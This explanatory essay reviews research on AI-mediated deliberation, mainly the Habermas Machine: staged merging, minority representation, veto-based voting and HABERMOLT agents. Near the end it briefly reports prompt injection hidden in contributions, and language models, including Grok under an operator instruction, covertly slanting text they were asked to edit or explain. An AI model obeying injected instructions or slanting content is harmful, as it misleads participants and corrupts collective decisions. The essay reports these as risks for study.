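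Panels can still be useful. Wichers, a critic of the machine, describes how a randomly selected assembly of 99 citizens helped to break Ireland's political deadlock on abortion. About 66% of voters then approved its recommendations. The assembly helped parties and the electorate to decide an issue they had been avoiding, but did not replace them. She also describes France's Great National Debate of 2019, which drew 1.9 million online contributions on a platform that mostly collected opinions. A tool that could turn such contributions into statements for people to criticise and revise would provide something that platform lacked, if it worked at that scale.

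Much of the disagreement disappears if panels supplement representative politics. In *Consensus Without Consequence*, Weil argues that citizens' assemblies work best as complements to legislatures, and that the harder problem is turning their recommendations into lasting policy that legislators will champion. Drawing on two decades of research on deliberative town halls, Neblo and co-authors want the law to give such forums a fixed route into existing institutions.

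The designers' own list of uses is compatible with this. It includes negotiations over a party's platform or the wording of legislation, university governance, and neighbourhood associations, all settings where organised groups already exist. The designers also point out that decisions affect many more people than can sit on a panel, so cheaper mediation could bring in some who would otherwise have no seat. The criticism is strong against anyone who hopes that panels could replace parties and unions, but the experiments give no reason to think that the machine would work less well for parties and unions than for panels.

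### Helping people talk instead

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, propose instead that AI should help people reflect, understand one another and take part in discussion, and leave the conclusions to them. They distinguish between AI that finds consensus among statements people have written and AI that writes a consensus statement itself. The platform Polis does the first by finding statements that otherwise opposed groups both support. People often misjudge what their opponents think, so showing them where they already agree can bring them closer without persuading anyone. A machine that writes the consensus statement risks producing agreement without the civic learning that, in their view, makes agreement valuable.

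The line between identifying agreement and generating it is less clear in practice. Enríquez and colleagues also want AI to summarise thousands of contributions, and summarising means choosing words and leaving things out. They cite research showing that language models' summaries underrepresent minority views. They mention the Habermas Machine among tools that identify agreement, although by their own distinction it generates agreement. The machine meets two of the safeguards they recommend, because people judge what it writes and choose from several options. It differs most clearly from their proposal in that participants never talk to each other.

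A recent DeepMind experiment, with Bakker among its authors, tested one form of this supporting role. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people in the United States to 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies in a live text chat: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, or live facial recognition by the police. Before the chat, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

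Li and colleagues scored the chats on an established index of discourse quality, which gives higher scores to people who justify their claims, respect counterarguments and look for consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62% of them did better than the median control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected alone, which showed no detectable gain over the control groups. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it was 0.38 standard deviations.

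The effect is modest, and Gemma 4, the Google language model that had acted as the chatbot, also did the scoring. If people picked up the chatbot's way of arguing, the model might have given them higher scores for it. Li and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with those of another Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages, which makes a large distortion less likely. The chatbot also improved people's understanding of the other side's reasons, but most differences in understanding between the conditions had faded by the end of the discussion.

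No group in the experiment used the Habermas Machine, so the results can't show that supporting a conversation works better than writing a group statement. The measures of success also differ, since a chat can be thoughtful and respectful without producing any text that its members endorse. The two approaches could be combined, and Tessler and colleagues have suggested that an AI could coach participants individually before a group convenes.

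The control groups' results may matter more for the Habermas Machine than the chatbot groups' results. The control groups had no AI help and no group statement to read, yet the gap between their two most distant members narrowed by 0.37 points during the chat, compared with 0.56 in the groups that had used the chatbot. In the DeepMind mediation experiments, people did not converge when they only read one another's opinions, but here they converged when they could reply. A fair test would therefore compare the machine with conversation without AI, and would measure members' opinions of each other afterwards as well as their opinions of the policy.

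## Whether it would represent people fairly at larger scale and with real stakes

The machine should have its greatest advantage over conversation in large groups, because a thousand people can't all talk to each other the way five can. The designers call scale a key promise of AI mediation, but they tested groups of at most five, whose members had nothing to win or lose. Later researchers have studied some of what those tests left out, mostly with simulated people.

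### Merging statements in stages

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues worry more about what the machine would write than about how much it would have to read. A thousand opinions of average length come to about 65,000 words, but the amount of text the best language models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. A statement that needs the endorsement of a thousand people might be short and bland. It might also rest on opinions the model had made up, and people would struggle to check the statement against the original opinions.

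They therefore suggest merging opinions in stages. A thousand residents discussing a local issue would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then sort the tables into ten clusters of ten and look for agreement within each cluster. A third stage would merge the ten cluster statements into one.

This would make checking much easier. In the 2024 experiments, opinions averaged 65 words and statements 126. At those lengths, a resident who wanted to follow her own view to the final text would read the ten opinions at her table, the ten table statements in her cluster and the ten cluster statements, about 3,200 words in total instead of 65,000. The residents together could check every merge.

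But merging in stages can also lose a minority's view. Suppose 30% of the residents oppose a proposal and the organisers seat everyone at random. Opponents would outnumber supporters at only about five of the 100 tables, and about ten more tables would split evenly. If each table's statement took the majority's side, the view of 300 people would appear in only five to fifteen of the 100 statements entering the second stage, and it could easily disappear there. This is a worst case, because the 2024 statements gave minorities at least their share of weight on average. But those experiments involved only one merge, so they don't show whether minorities would keep that weight through three. The plan also doesn't specify who would rank and criticise the statements at the later stages.

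Tessler and colleagues also suggest using AI critics to help with checking, citing an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible problems. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes tracing every clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. A program would remove a contribution, rewrite the clause and check whether it changed. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, with extra challenges for people whose views are poorly represented. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint still to be tested.

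### Minority opinions in large summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides some evidence on how well models represent people when summarising a thousand opinions in one step. Researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model tested was worse at representing participants who said yes than at representing everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models in the researchers' overall ranking were only about 0.07 apart.

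They also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same relative size showed almost no gap, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Many people who thought of themselves as a minority had written something uncertain, for example that more data was needed. A summary may represent such an opinion badly because it contains little to represent. Losing an unusual argument is more worrying, since one of the main reasons to consult many people is to bring out points that others missed.

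A model trained on human judgements produced the scores, and it was less reliable on representation than on the other qualities it scored. A difference of 0.02 therefore means little, but the larger gap on tariffs is harder to dismiss. The models also wrote their summaries without voting or the critiques that raised the minority's weight in the Habermas Machine, so the results are mainly a reason for caution about drafting from large numbers of opinions.

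In a separate test with up to 300 opinions per question, summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off. First-stage tables could perhaps have more than ten people, which would mean fewer merges.

### What an equal vote leaves out

Most of the votes are predictions from the personalised reward model, so an equal vote is worth less to the people whose preferences it predicts least accurately. Suppose the model predicts which of two drafts a member prefers with 80% accuracy for most members, but with only 55% accuracy, barely better than chance, for one who writes in an unfamiliar dialect.

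Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this risk for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. People over 65 were also underrepresented in the training data. To address the risk, the system could ask a clarifying question when its prediction of someone's views is uncertain, or count a range of likely ballots for that person instead of a single predicted ballot.

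A more powerful language model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2024 the fine-tuned Chinchilla reward model beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large general-purpose Google model given only a prompt. Tessler and colleagues credit the fine-tuning on people's actual preferences. That comparison is now old, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found something similar in 2025 with a small model trained to predict how a person would rate a summary, given that person's own opinion. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the real ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer general-purpose models may do better. Even the specialised model left most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, which is a reason for caution about any election that runs on predicted votes.

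Accurate predictions still wouldn't help someone whose preferred statement never appears among the drafts. The 2024 system had no special mechanism for varying the drafts beyond preventing exact duplicates.

### Attempts at formal guarantees

Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for the minority in every group, rather than influence on average. They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets any set of voters block statements in proportion to their numbers. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same drafts to it and those make up more than 70% of all the drafts.

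Suppose that in a group of ten members ranking ten drafts, seven rank draft A first and the other three rank it last. Under the Schulze method A wins, because it beats every other draft by 7 to 3. Under the veto rule the three can block A, because they all prefer the other nine drafts, or 90% of the total. But even if the three rank all the drafts identically, they can block only the two they like least, so they can't dictate the winner.

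Whether a lone dissenter can block a statement depends on the number of drafts. In a group of five, one person is a fifth of the voters, and so would need to prefer more than 80% of the drafts to the one they want to block. With four drafts, the other three make up only 75%, so one person can't block any. With 16, the same person could block the three they like least. To protect a lone dissenter in the Habermas Machine, the rule would therefore have to apply to the simulated election, where the votes are predictions.

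Chooi and colleagues also argue that the designers' main argument for the Schulze method is a reason against it. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. The Schulze method treats the 99 as one, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. The veto rule counts all 99, so even a very small minority can block the insult. But under this rule, what counts as reasonable depends on what the model tends to write. If it wrote mostly insults, the same minority would lose its veto, so voters need to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable.

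To find a statement that nobody can block, their procedure generates many drafts, then picks voters at random and has each delete their least favourite until one draft is left. The number of drafts it needs doesn't depend on the size of the population, which is attractive for mass deliberation, but it can still be very large. For 95% confidence and a tolerance of ten percentage points in the veto condition, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts. People can't compare that many, so a model would have to vote for them, and the guarantee would cover only the preferences it predicts.

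Much smaller samples worked well in simulations, in which GPT-5-mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds. Chooi and colleagues measured how much they would have to relax the veto condition before nobody could block the winner, so zero is ideal. On abortion, a veto-based rule scored 0.0008 on average, the Schulze method 0.0108 and a random choice 0.0609. The Schulze method's score was more than ten times the veto rule's, but still only about one percentage point. On this evidence, the veto rule mainly protects against rare bad outcomes.

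The drafting model caused more trouble. A GPT model wrote a common statement on abortion from 20 statements by an all-conservative group of voters. It scored 0.23, worse than the 0.18 for a statement chosen at random. Adding descriptions of the voters improved the score to 0.11. Chooi and colleagues had expected a model tuned to the general population to struggle with a group that leans strongly one way. An assembly in a conservative town could have this problem even if every vote were counted perfectly.

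Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to make the drafting itself fair. They represent each member with a language model given that member's opinion, and treat the probability it assigns to a possible next word as a sign of how well the word suits the member. If the text so far is "The council should", one member's model might give "ban" a probability of 60% and another's 1%, while both give "limit" 20%. A search that prioritizes the least satisfied member would choose "limit". The actual search keeps several partial texts and compares longer sequences, so the result doesn't depend on a single cautious word.

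The formal guarantee covers only a lottery over possible statements. It ensures that no subgroup could use its proportional share of the probability to create a lottery that is better for some of its members and worse for none. Most groups need a single statement. Blair and Larson offer a search method for finding one, but it has no such guarantee.

They compared their methods with a version of the Habermas Machine that they ran from DeepMind's public code, using small, prompted general-purpose models to write the statements in place of the fine-tuned Chinchilla. The score measured how unlikely a statement was under the model of the least satisfied member, so lower was better. The rebuilt machine scored 15.5 with one candidate and still about 15.5 with 50. Generating 50 drafts and picking the one with the best score gave 7.4.

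That comparison favored the simpler method, which chose its draft by the same score used to judge it, while the Habermas Machine chose by election. The flat result also doesn't rule out that people would benefit from more candidates, since no people rated the statements. Blair and Larson had earlier found that a similar score tracked the ratings of 42 people only weakly. When GPT-4.1 ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each member, picking from 50 drafts again did best, and the word-by-word search finished only slightly ahead of the rebuilt machine.

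### Steering and insincere input

An accurate and fair vote could still produce a slanted statement if everything the model writes leans the same way. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the posts' opinions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism.

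The researchers then simulated what would happen if many people used such a tool. In their model, people keep some of their original opinion and take the rest from the posts they see. Each edited post passes on part of the slant, and readers pass it on again in posts of their own. In the simplest version, where everyone uses the tool, the final shift in average opinion is the initial bias multiplied by

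(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

where λ is the weight people give to their original opinion and m is the share of an opinion that survives editing. If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.9, so a slant of two points becomes almost four. In simulations on a real Twitter network, where 60% of users had the tool, the shift in opinion on abortion reached up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

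The Habermas Machine doesn't circulate posts around a network, and its users can reject a slanted draft. But they can only choose among the drafts they see. If all of these lean the same way, voting won't remove the slant. Merging in stages would also give the model three chances to introduce a slant. The designers' 2024 test for bias was inconclusive even with a single merge.

The operator can introduce a slant too. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses the language model Grok to explain posts. Grok's explanations supported the stance of anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than that of pro-choice posts. Most of this difference came from one line in X's instructions, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the difference was not statistically significant. A government or company that ran a mediator could alter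 the mediator's statements just as easily, which is a good reason to publish the instructions.

Participants may also try to steer the result. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people stating their views sincerely. Nobody gained anything by lying in the experiments, but people could in a dispute over new housing. A resident who could accept 50 new homes might write that she would accept none, hoping to end up with 20. Rankings keep her from exaggerating how strongly she feels, but she can still misstate what she wants. If revised statements tend to move towards the people who object, an organised group could also learn to object to statements it finds acceptable.

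Tessler and colleagues don't know how well such tactics would work. The system's complexity makes them hard to plan, but people who use it repeatedly may learn what succeeds. The team wants researchers to attack the system deliberately before anyone relies on it, and perhaps to design a voting rule that accounts for strategic behaviour. Zaghouani also warns of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model inside a contribution.

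### Stand-ins, sceptics and public use

Even with a good mediator, people have to find time to write, read and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which Bakker co-authored, describes a public research platform where AI agents do this for them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At regular intervals, it looks for open deliberations, joins those it judges it has enough information for, writes an opinion and ranks the candidate statements. It can also propose a statement. The platform picks the winner using the Schulze method. Users can correct anything their agent has done.

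By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote without interviewing the user on the topic were more alike (average similarity 0.75) than those they wrote after an interview (0.65). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents' opinions partly reflected the language model rather than the users. Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but an agent isn't accountable to a user who never checks what it does.

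Habermolt also gives some support to the worry about bland statements. Low and colleagues had two AI judges compare ten ways of producing a statement. The platform's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Dong and colleagues had found that vagueness didn't win broader support in the Habermas Machine's groups of five, so the problem may depend on the size of the group or on who votes.

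Some people won't want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They judged the idea without seeing any actual statements, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, an AI-run assembly won't represent them, however fairly it treats those who come. The favourable surveys from the DeepMind experiments can't show whether sceptics would stay away, because they covered only people who had agreed to take part.

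How much these weaknesses matter depends on how much power the statements have. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for this, though it is meant for decisions about AI, such as rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. At level 0 an authority decides alone. At level 1 a democratic process advises it, at level 2 the process writes a decision that the authority can veto, and at level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4 such processes start automatically under agreed conditions, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how they take place.

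Ovadya and colleagues pair the scale with a system card, a form for assessing whether a process is good enough for the power it has. Its criteria include whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the public accepts it as legitimate. They warn that giving binding power to a weak process could commit people to a bad decision. The Habermas Machine's designers intend its statements as proposals, which fits level 1, but even an advisory statement can influence decisions if officials present it as the view of a thousand residents.

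In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues still described using the machine for public decisions as a future step. The questions they left open included whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes were real, and whether trust in the machine could survive a political fight.
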